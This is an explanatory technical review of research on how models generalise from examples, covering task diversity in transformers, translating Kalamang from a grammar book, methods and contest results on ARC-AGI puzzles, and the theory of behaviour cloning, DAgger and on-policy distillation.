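Goddard and colleagues then varied the cap's half-angle across 12 values and the number of training tasks across ten, from 4 to 2,048. They trained four networks for each combination, 480 in all. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap did well everywhere. The number of training tasks is therefore a poor measure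 of task diversity, which also depends on how much the tasks differ.

The 120° figure held for networks with two, three and ten layers, but it varied with the type of task. The change came at about 135° when the answers were yes or no. When each task was a small neural network, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity differently, using low-dimensional subspaces, and also finds that transformers can solve tasks from regions that had zero probability in training.

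Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks, and others in which they failed on inputs from a new source. Goddard's team suspects that the training inputs in the second group of experiments were too uniform. When the team confined the inputs, rather than the tasks, to a cap, they found a similar but noisier change at about 105°.

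### When the rule has a different form

All the tasks in the main cap experiment were linear, so one fitting procedure could solve them all. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the form of the rule. They trained one transformer on linear tasks, one on quadratic tasks (where the answer is a weighted sum of the squared inputs), and one on tasks made from small neural networks. They then tested each transformer on all three kinds of task.

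Each transformer did well on new tasks from the family it was trained on. Given enough examples from another family, it did about as well as a conventional model of its own family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. So the transformer trained on linear tasks fitted the best linear rule to quadratic data. That rule can be useless. For example, if *y* = 3*x*², the inputs 1 and −1 both have the answer 3, so the best straight line through zero is flat and predicts 0 for every input. For the transformers trained on linear and quadratic tasks, error also spiked when the number of examples equalled the number of unknown weights, as it is known to do in linear regression.

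Increasing the number of linear training tasks to a million, far above the turning point that Raventós and colleagues found, did not help with the other families. Training on all three families did help, but only by giving the network more families to draw on. On four further kinds of task, such as cubic ones, this network did about as well as the best of the three networks trained on a single family. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that the examples in the prompt shift weight towards training tasks that fit those examples well and have similar inputs.

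They found signs of the same behaviour in language models. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, examples that paired words with their opposites or translations spelled backwards. It tended to reverse the word in the question instead of reversing its opposite or translation. It also scored close to the 10% expected from guessing at sorting vectors into ten classes by a random rule, even after hundreds of examples. It did much better when it could copy the answer from an earlier occurrence. A small transformer trained on such sorting tasks could do them, so they are learnable. But the inputs were raw numerical vectors standing for unrelated words, which are so unlike normal text that failure on them is weak evidence about more natural tasks.

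Wang and colleagues also suggest how language models can sort sentences by sentiment when a prompt replaces "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Although this looks like learning something new, a model could do it by judging the sentiment as usual, finding an earlier sentence with the same sentiment and copying its label. In their experiments, small transformers trained on many different labels learned to handle unfamiliar ones this way, but only when the underlying rule came from a familiar family.

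These findings conflict less with those of Goddard and colleagues than they seem to. A network trained on a wide cap can learn a procedure that works for every linear task, but that training doesn't reward it for learning to fit quadratic ones. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that learns to fit one family of rules and, given enough variety in training, generalises to the whole family. The caps roughly indicate how much of the family the training has to include.

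The two papers disagree about the Bayesian account. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model assigns probability only to tasks within its training distribution. Goddard and colleagues' networks solved tasks that had zero probability in training, so the suggestion holds only if "distribution" means the whole family of tasks. Wang and colleagues also say their work refutes Raventós and colleagues, which goes too far. They showed that training on more linear tasks doesn't help with quadratic ones, but Raventós and colleagues had tested only new linear tasks.

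Much depends on how many families of task a language model's training text contains. Wang and colleagues accept that models may succeed on apparently new tasks because their training included similar ones. Raventós and colleagues add that nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

### Measuring how well the training fits the test

Researchers can predict how much a mismatch between training and test tasks will matter if they know how both sets of tasks vary. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression. Part of the error depends on whether the hidden weights that vary most in the test tasks also vary a lot in training.

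A simple version of their measure divides the variance of each hidden weight in the test tasks by its variance in training, and averages the results. Suppose two hidden weights have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in training. If the test tasks vary in the same way, the measure is 1. If they vary only in the first weight, with a variance of 2, it falls to 0.56. If they vary only in the second, also with a variance of 2, it rises to 5. The second weight varied little in training, so accounting for it did little to reduce the network's training error.

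The full measure also accounts for noise, prompt length and the number of training tasks and sequences. In a more realistic two-layer transformer, the full measure's rank correlation with test error was 0.99. The simple version reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from comparing the variances.

The formula implies two exceptions to the usual advice to train on more tasks and to match them to the test tasks. Adding training tasks can increase the error when the test tasks depend mainly on weights that vary little in training. When training tasks are scarce, a network may do better if those tasks concentrate even more strongly on the most important directions than the test tasks do, though this advantage shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

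Letey and colleagues assume that tasks are spread evenly around zero, so a task and its opposite are always equally familiar. Their measure therefore doesn't directly apply to the caps, where the opposite of the centre was the most distant task.

### Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, provides a more natural test because it is almost absent from the text on which language models train. In 2024, the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book gave models a grammar of Kalamang in the prompt and asked them to translate to and from English. They had some success, which suggested that a model could learn a language from a linguist's description.

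Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book had helped. The 500-page grammar contains explanations and more than 1,000 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The researchers gave each separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could take the whole book in one prompt. They also combined the benchmark's two sets of 50 test sentences, which they considered too small and too easy to support broad conclusions. Their score measures how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match.

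| Contents of the prompt | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated sentences and words | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Its sentences in a cleaner format, with grammatical labels | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

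The explanations make up more than four fifths of the book's text, yet they helped translation less than a plain word list did. Adding them to the translated material made practically no difference to translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the translated material, but only 0.7 points higher when the sentences were in the cleaner format. Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences. They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani, which the model had probably seen a little of in training.

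"Almost all" is a fair summary for translation into English but slightly too strong for translation into Kalamang. The grammatical labels in the cleaner format are a linguist's analysis, so the comparison that gives 0.7 doesn't remove all the grammar. The explanations on their own also doubled the score, perhaps because they mention many Kalamang words. A later model might make better use of the explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did.

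Grammatical information helped more when it was compact and the task was about grammar. Aycock and colleagues gave the model a list of Kalamang's general features, such as its word order, and asked it to tell real sentences from scrambled ones. It did up to 8% better with this list than with the whole book. The model could therefore use some grammatical facts, but a long description didn't improve its translations.

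The model had already learned to translate many other languages, though Kalamang was new to it. The sentences supplied Kalamang words and patterns, much as a prompt supplies the hidden weights for a network that can already fit linear rules. The task did not require a general model either. Aycock and colleagues took a small model that can only translate, already trained on about 200 other languages, and trained it further on the book's 1,200 or so sentences. When translating into Kalamang, it came within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book.

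## Training and searching on the task itself

The small translation model learned Kalamang through further training on about 1,200 sentences, but an ARC puzzle usually has only three demonstrations. Plain training on three examples would mostly teach a network to reproduce them, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from the same examples by using more computation. They have mostly tested these methods on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format that ARC Prize released in 2025.

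### Practising on three demonstrations

In test-time training, a model updates its weights on the examples of the task it is about to answer, and discards the update afterwards. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Llama language models with one to eight billion weights.

Akyürek and colleagues first turn one puzzle into many practice puzzles. They hide the output of one demonstration and have the model predict it from the others. In the fill puzzle, for instance, the model would see the pairs for colours 1 and 4 and have to predict a grid of sixes. Three choices of hidden output and two orders for the remaining pairs give six practice puzzles. Applying the same rotation or reflection to every grid in a practice puzzle brings the total to 48, and swapping colours gives many more. They used at most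 250 per puzzle.

The model then trains on these practice puzzles. To save computation, the method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a new LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each test puzzle. The model then answers several rotated and reflected versions of the real test input, and a program reverses the transformation on each answer. The three most frequent answers from each transformation go into a final vote, and the method submits the top two as its two permitted attempts.

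The rotated puzzles give the model practice at working out a rule from demonstrations, and probably also steer it towards rules that work the same way in every orientation. They contain no new evidence about the original puzzle's rule. All three coloured cells in the fill puzzle are on the left, so after a clockwise quarter-turn they are all at the top, and a top-row rule fits as well as the left-column rule did before.

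Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the one-billion-weight model and 80 evaluation puzzles.

| Version of the method | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the visible demonstrations | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, without other demonstrations beside them | 18 |
| No rotations, reflections or colour swaps | 13 |
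| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper gives some of these figures as percentages, but it also describes a loss of 16 puzzles as a 55% drop, which is right only if the full method solved 29 puzzles.

Test-time training raised the largest model's score across all 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. Test-time training a model from another team, BARC, gave 53.0%, and adding BARC's program search raised the score to about 62%, close to the average human score of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on some of the public puzzles, and that Llama's original training data might have included public puzzles.

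The models had also trained on many artificial ARC-like puzzles beforehand, so the three demonstrations were far from their only source of information. A second experiment left out that preparation. It used 27 language and reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, with ten solved examples each and no rotations to exploit. Accuracy was 50.5% when the examples were only in the prompt and 57.8% when the model also trained on them, so the model had not learned all it could from the prompt alone. Results varied widely by task. Accuracy rose sharply on matching brackets but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation.

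### The shortest description of one puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, started from random weights and used a single puzzle as the only training data. Their system, CompressARC, follows the minimum description length principle, which prefers whichever rule gives the shortest complete description of the data. Ferré's *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) states it as

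$$L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

Here *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to describe what the rule doesn't explain. Lengths correspond to probabilities through *L*(*x*) = −log *P*(*x*), so choosing the shortest description amounts to Bayesian prediction with a prior that favours short rules.

A cell with ten possible values takes about 3.3 bits, so writing out the three outputs of the fill puzzle takes about 40 bits. If the fill rule takes 20 bits to state, it halves the description, because it fully determines the outputs. The rule that stores the three answers saves nothing, since it has to contain all 40 bits. With only one demonstration, writing out the output would take 13 bits, so the 20-bit fill rule would not shorten the description.

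Trying every possible program in order of length would take far too long. CompressARC instead uses gradient descent to fit a network that turns random numbers *z* into the whole puzzle, including the missing output. It minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}(\text{network's output}, \text{known grids}).$$

The first term measures how many bits it takes to specify the values of *z* that the network needs, compared with drawing them at random from a standard normal distribution. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The formula does not include the missing output, so the network fills it in using whatever regularities it used to compress the known grids.

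CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, the network drew the lines in the right places. By step 200 it was filling the areas between them with blobs of colour, and by step 350 most boxes had the right colour. Afterwards, Liao and Gu found that *z* held the positions of the lines, a table matching colours to directions, and almost nothing else. In some repeat runs, the network lost the positions or the table early on and usually failed to solve the puzzle.

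The name "compression" fits the method only loosely, because the quantity it minimises doesn't include the bits needed to store the weights. Even at one bit each, 76,000 weights would take more space than the largest possible puzzle with three demonstrations, which needs about 21,000 bits.

Much of CompressARC's performance comes from the network's design. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the same puzzles. Liao and Gu built their network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. CompressARC solves a fifth of the puzzles without learning from any others, but Liao and Gu used the ARC training puzzles to decide what to build into the network.

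### Revising a draft answer

The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, is a network with two layers and seven million weights that repeatedly improves a draft. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives it three inputs: the puzzle's input grid *x*, the current answer *y*, and a set of working notes *z*. The network updates its notes six times and then its answer once:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z).$$

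It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, so one answer can take 336 passes through the same small network. During training, comparing the draft with the correct output after every round teaches the network to improve whatever draft it has. The procedure solves up to 1,000 rotated, shifted and recoloured versions of each puzzle and submits the most common results.

TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. A conventional network that had almost four times as many weights and predicted the output directly scored 21.0% and 0%. According to an ARC Prize analysis cited by Jolicoeur-Martineau, correcting the draft over several rounds raised the score of TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 19% to 39%, while the extra recursion within each round added only about three points. Jolicoeur-Martineau's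 changes made the inner recursion much more useful, but the experiments isolating this effect used Sudoku rather than ARC. In those experiments, a four-layer network did worse than a two-layer one, probably because it overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

### Which methods train on other puzzles

CompressARC learns a puzzle using only examples of that puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe TRM the same way and group the two as "zero-pretraining" methods, but TRM trains on many puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) lists the training data for TRM's ARC-AGI-2 version: 1,000 complete training puzzles, 160 puzzles from a related collection, and the demonstrations of all 120 evaluation puzzles. The training takes two to three days on four high-end graphics processors. TRM has no pretraining only in the sense that its network starts from random weights and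 never trains on internet text.

Other small systems trained from scratch also learn from many puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, designed to suit two-dimensional grids. Both scores are self-reported.

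| System | ARC puzzles it trains on besides the one it is solving | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | 20% | 4% |
| HRM, evaluation puzzles only | Demonstrations of the other evaluation puzzles | 31% | – |
| HRM, usual training | Training puzzles and demonstrations of evaluation puzzles | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | The same | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's transformer | The same | 44% | 7% |
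| Cognizant's transformer | ARC training data | about 76% | about 17% |

The two HRM rows are the most informative comparison because both use the same system. HRM kept three quarters of its score when it was trained only on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles.

TRM also depends on training for each new puzzle in a way that a language model does not. Each puzzle has its own learned vector, a list of numbers that determines which rule the network applies, and the network never receives the puzzle's demonstrations alongside the test input. A new puzzle starts with an untrained vector. McGovern tested whether a trained TRM could learn new puzzles by adjusting only these vectors. Success would have meant that the network already had the skills it needed and the vector only had to select among them. The score was close to zero, though the test was severe because that TRM had been trained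 on ARC-AGI-1 and the new puzzles came from the harder ARC-AGI-2. McGovern had to retrain all the weights on the new demonstrations, which gave 6.67% on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within the contest's limits on computing power.

### Separating the two kinds of training

The systems in the table differ in design as well as training, so their scores don't show how much each kind of training contributes. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, varied both kinds of training while keeping each design fixed. They used TRM and VARC, an 18-million-weight network that treats a puzzle as one image to turn into another. They pretrained both networks only on the demonstrations of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. They then trained each network on each evaluation puzzle separately, restoring its pretrained weights before the next.

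They tried five amounts of pretraining, including none, and four settings for test-time training. The network trained on variants of each demonstration about 5,100 times in the low-budget settings and about 100,000 times in the high-budget settings. The best results were as follows.

| Network and test-time budget | No pretraining | Best pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| VARC, low | 26.1% | 34.9% |
| VARC, high | 35.5% | 40.0% |
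| TRM, low | 2.4% | 32.3% |
| TRM, high | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Raising the test-time budget helped in every comparison. Pretraining helped TRM in every case and VARC in most. Each kind of training added less when the network already had a lot of the other, so they partly substitute for one another. VARC scored 34.9% with pretraining and a low test-time budget, and 35.5% with a high budget and no pretraining. The first approach took about 99 hours on one graphics processor, including 87 hours of pretraining that could be reused for later puzzles. The second took 198 hours and would take as long again for another 400 puzzles.

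More pretraining sometimes lowered scores. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck raised the number of variants per pretraining puzzle from 51 to 1,001, VARC's score fell in all eight comparisons. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain TRM's 18-point gain from pretraining at the high budget.

The study also shows how far published scores depend on extra data. VARC originally scored 54.5% after pretraining on some 400,000 generated examples of the training puzzles, which Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out. TRM originally scored 44.6% after training on the demonstrations of all the evaluation puzzles at once.

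### Searching for a program

Another approach is to write candidate rules as programs and test them. The search runs each program on the demonstration inputs and discards or revises the program if any output is wrong. Once a program reproduces every demonstration, the search runs it on the test input to produce the answer.

Early systems built their candidates from a hand-written library of operations such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object. With 100 operations, there are a million possible chains of three but ten billion chains of five, so searching them works only for puzzles with short solutions. Liao and Gu cite a score of 40% for such a search on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. When designing ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize removed or changed puzzles that were vulnerable to this kind of search.

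Language models can make the search more selective by proposing plausible programs and revising them in response to errors. Chollet and colleagues describe several such systems from 2025. Jeremy Berman's system writes candidate rules in English and improves them over several generations. E. Pang's writes them in Python and builds up a library of useful pieces. A third system, SOAR, also trains its language model further on the record of its own searches.

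*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It searches for programs that compress a puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. Case and Danger report that it solves 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each. Like CompressARC, AlexNot gets its prior from its developers.

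Programs and networks tend to solve different puzzles, but test-time training can increase the overlap. BARC's network originally solved 42.2% of the puzzles that BARC's program search could solve, and 73.5% after Akyürek and colleagues added their test-time training.

### The contests and the price of refinement

The 2025 ARC Prize contest tested these methods on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a strict limit on computing power. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. NVIDIA, which employs both members of the team, says they fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on large amounts of artificial data and then used test-time training. The third-placed team, which scored 12.64%, also used test-time training. The runner-up scored 16.53% with a model that repeatedly refined its own output.

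The limit covered only the contest run, so entrants could prepare their models for as long as they liked beforehand. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, note that the winning teams needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. They also surveyed 82 approaches and found that every type of method scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The small networks' scores fell further, CompressARC's by a factor of five and TRM's by a factor of nearly six.

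Outside the contest, developers can get better results by paying to run a commercial model many times. The company Poetiq built a harness (software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts) that has Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and revise solutions. Chollet and colleagues report that the harness raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Each additional puzzle solved therefore cost about $131.

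Money is sometimes better spent on generating separate solutions than on revising them. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produces up to 29 separate solutions from text, images and code. Language models then compare the reasoning behind them and choose two answers. The system scored 72.9% on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. Land found that iterative refinement made the candidate solutions more alike and the results worse. One possible reason is that revision needs an error to correct, and a wrong rule that fits every demonstration produces no visible error.

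The 2026 contest is the last to use ARC-AGI-2. Its target is 85%, but according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top score will win the grand prize even if it falls short. Case and Danger say that AlexNot and the NVARC system together reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, another sign that the two approaches complement each other. A parallel contest uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. At the end of June, ARC Prize gave first place in that contest to a small open language model that plays by writing and running programs.

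Hand-made harnesses can be very narrow. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cites ARC-AGI-3 tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, using one such harness, scored 97.1% in a familiar game and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

### Something to test a guess against

All these methods need a way to tell whether a guess is good. Akyürek and colleagues' version of test-time training requires at least two demonstrations, one to hide and another from which to infer the rule. CompressARC measures its errors on the known grids, and program search runs its candidates on the demonstrations. When a task has no solved examples, a separate checker can take their place. For example, a programmer might supply tests that the finished code has to pass without knowing how to write the code.

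Chollet and colleagues conclude that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a domain if their training covered enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. More computation then helps a system find a rule that passes the check, but it doesn't eliminate wrong rules that also fit all of a puzzle's demonstrations. A chief executive's decisions are even harder to check, because their results may take years to appear and a company can try only one strategy at a time.

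## What demonstrations can and cannot teach

A demonstration shows the steps to a solution, such as a person's movements while operating a robot or the working of a mathematics problem, whereas an ARC puzzle shows only finished grids. In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce what a demonstrator did, usually without receiving a score for the results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this suits tasks such as robotic grasping, which people can easily demonstrate but would struggle to turn into a formula that rewards good attempts.

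### Predicting the next action

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each step of a demonstration as a solved example. The input is the situation *s* that the demonstrator faced, and the correct answer is the action *a* that the demonstrator took. The network, π, gives every possible action a probability, and training minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

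over *n* demonstrations of *T* steps each. A step adds 0.22 to this loss if the network gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 80%, and 4.6 if it gave that action only 1%.

A language model that learns to predict the next word is also cloning behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. Each action adds its token to the text. When a model trains on web pages, its demonstrators are the people who wrote them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on questions paired with good answers, so the demonstrators are whoever wrote those answers.

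Distillation is closely related to imitation, but the demonstrator, or teacher, is another network, and the learner sees the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, illustrate the difference with a car at a crossroads. An imitator learns only that the demonstrator turned right, whereas a distilled network might learn that the teacher gave turning right a probability of 80%. An imitator would have to watch about 100 turns at the same crossroads to estimate that figure to within eight percentage points, so a teacher's probabilities are especially useful when demonstrations are scarce.

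### How one mistake leads to others

A network trained to imitate a careful driver has hardly any examples of driving from the verge of the road. If a small steering error takes the car there, the network's next action is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors can compound, so that the network's total error, beyond the driver's own, grows with the square of the task's length.

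Suppose a task takes *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations that the demonstrator encounters, the clone chooses a different action with an average probability of ε per step. The chance that it departs from the demonstrator at least once during a run is then at most *T*ε. Until that happens, the clone does exactly what the demonstrator would have done. Afterwards it may be in situations that the demonstrator never visited and go wrong at every remaining step, which costs at most *T*. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

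$$T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the clone has at most a 10% chance of making an error during a run, and an error can lead to a loss of up to 100, so the expected loss is at most 10. If its errors are spread evenly over the run and it never recovers from one, the expected loss is about 4.9. The expected loss reaches 10 if the clone errs only at the first step, with a probability of 10%, and that error ruins the whole run.

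Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A network first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. DAgger adds these labelled examples to the earlier data, retrains the network on everything, and repeats. The training data gradually comes to include examples of how to recover from the network's own mistakes.

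How much this helps depends on whether the demonstrator could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Extending the learner's part by one step adds a cost only if the two disagree at that step, so it adds at most *u*ε on average. After *T* such extensions the learner controls the whole run, and the extra cost is at most

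$$uT\varepsilon.$$

| Steps, with ε = 0.001 | Limit for cloning | Limit with corrections, *u* = 1 | Limit with corrections, *u* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

At 1,000 steps, the limit for cloning is as bad as being wrong at every step, so it guarantees nothing. Corrections don't improve the guarantee if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, because *u* is then as large as *T*.

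The comparison slightly favours DAgger because ε means different things in the two bounds. For cloning, it is the error in the demonstrator's situations. For DAgger, it is the error in the learner's own situations, which may be more varied and harder to learn. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game with a human demonstrator and on a Super Mario game with a planning program as the demonstrator. However, it needs a demonstrator available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible.

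### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster and colleagues found that cloning can do much better than the older bound suggests. Let *R* be the most reward that a whole run can earn, and |Π| the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner considers. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation and its policy is on the learner's list, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

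$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The formula for this limit does not include the number of steps. With *R* = 1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.14 after 1,000 demonstrations, whether each has ten steps or 10,000.

This is because enough demonstrations will usually expose every wrong policy. Suppose a wrong policy departs from the demonstrator at some point in 2% of runs. Each demonstration then has a 2% chance of exposing it, so the probability that it survives 1,000 demonstrations is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰. Even with a million such policies, the expected number of survivors is only about 0.002. Longer runs give a policy more chances to go wrong, but they also make each demonstration more likely to expose it. The two results do not conflict, because the older bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues assume a fixed number of demonstrations.

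The result depends on several conditions. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, *R* equals *T* and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the task, though no longer with its square. The policies must also share what they learn across steps, as a transformer does by using the same weights for every token. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the list of policies grows with the length of the task, and DAgger-style corrections can again help. Demonstrators who act partly at random are harder to copy. When every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to copy them grows, in the worst case, with the square of the task's length.

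Foster and colleagues prove that, under the favourable conditions, no method can improve on cloning for every list of policies, even one that can question the demonstrator throughout. Their experiments support the theory. Clones of agents playing the Atari game BeamRider or controlling a simulated walking figure did not fall further behind as the runs got longer. In simplified tests on text, length also made little difference, though the results were less clear.

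If a system learned from the full records of 500 executives, the sample size in the bound would be the number of careers, not the number of decisions, because decisions within one career are not independent. With *R* = 1 and a million candidate policies, the bound would be 0.28. This is a worst-case guarantee, so more decisions could still help in practice. But real executives would not meet its conditions, since they often act on information that nobody recorded.

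### Demonstrators who make mistakes

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model supplies its preferred next token or its next-token probabilities at each position. This applies the idea behind DAgger to text. In practice, it often works better than supervised fine-tuning, although the theory of perfect demonstrators gives little reason to expect it to help.

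Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation based on noise. In their model, the demonstrator follows an ideal policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise makes a random error. The learner sees only this noisy demonstrator but has to do as well as the ideal one. Even if it knows exactly what the noise is like, learning from fixed demonstrations can multiply the number it needs by about

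$$(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}.$$

With 1% noise, that is a factor of 2.8 for a task of 100 steps and about 24,000 for one of 1,000 steps. Only about one demonstration in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without an error. If an early error leads to entirely different situations, hardly any demonstrations show what to do near the end of a correct run.

When the learner produces the run and the teacher only labels it, the teacher's errors no longer take the run off course. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in this setting the number of runs needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. It does not have to grow at all if the ideal policy is deterministic, and the noise in the labels is moderate and not concentrated on one wrong action.

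They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7), with the intermediate steps written out. With an accurate teacher, most methods worked and ordinary cloning learned fastest. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of error at each token and made all its output wrong after the first error. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Their own variants, which always continue from the student's most probable token, reached perfect accuracy. Standard distillation samples the student's tokens at random, so it probably spent much of its time in runs that had already gone wrong, where the teacher's labels were useless.

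A second experiment used school mathematics problems from the GSM-8K benchmark, with a Google model of about a billion weights as the teacher and one of 270 million as the student. The team made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At the normal temperature, the teacher solved 59.89% of the problems, and every on-policy method clearly beat fine-tuning. Foster and colleagues' result requires that the student be able to reproduce the teacher exactly, which this much smaller student may not have been able to do. At a high temperature, the teacher solved none of the problems, and only one of the five methods taught the student anything.

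### What the demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations have limits, however many there are. They may never show the action a task needs, may omit the demonstrator's reasons, and may contain errors. For some tasks, there may be no demonstrations at all.

Suppose a courier always crosses a river by the north bridge, which takes 30 minutes. The south bridge might take 20 minutes or 60, but the courier's records would be the same in either case. A learner that stays with the north bridge may lose 10 minutes a trip, and one that switches may lose 30. One trial crossing of the south bridge would show which is faster. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that this problem can arise even when the learner knows the exact distribution of the demonstrations. Watching the courier longer would therefore not help the learner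 choose, though knowledge from other tasks, such as how to read a map, might.

A different problem arises when demonstrations leave out the reasons for the demonstrator's actions. For example, a doctor might examine each patient's throat and give antibiotics to the half who have a bacterial infection. If the records do not include what the doctor saw, the best a clone can do is prescribe antibiotics to each patient with a probability of one half. It then prescribes them as often as the doctor did but makes the wrong decision for half the patients.

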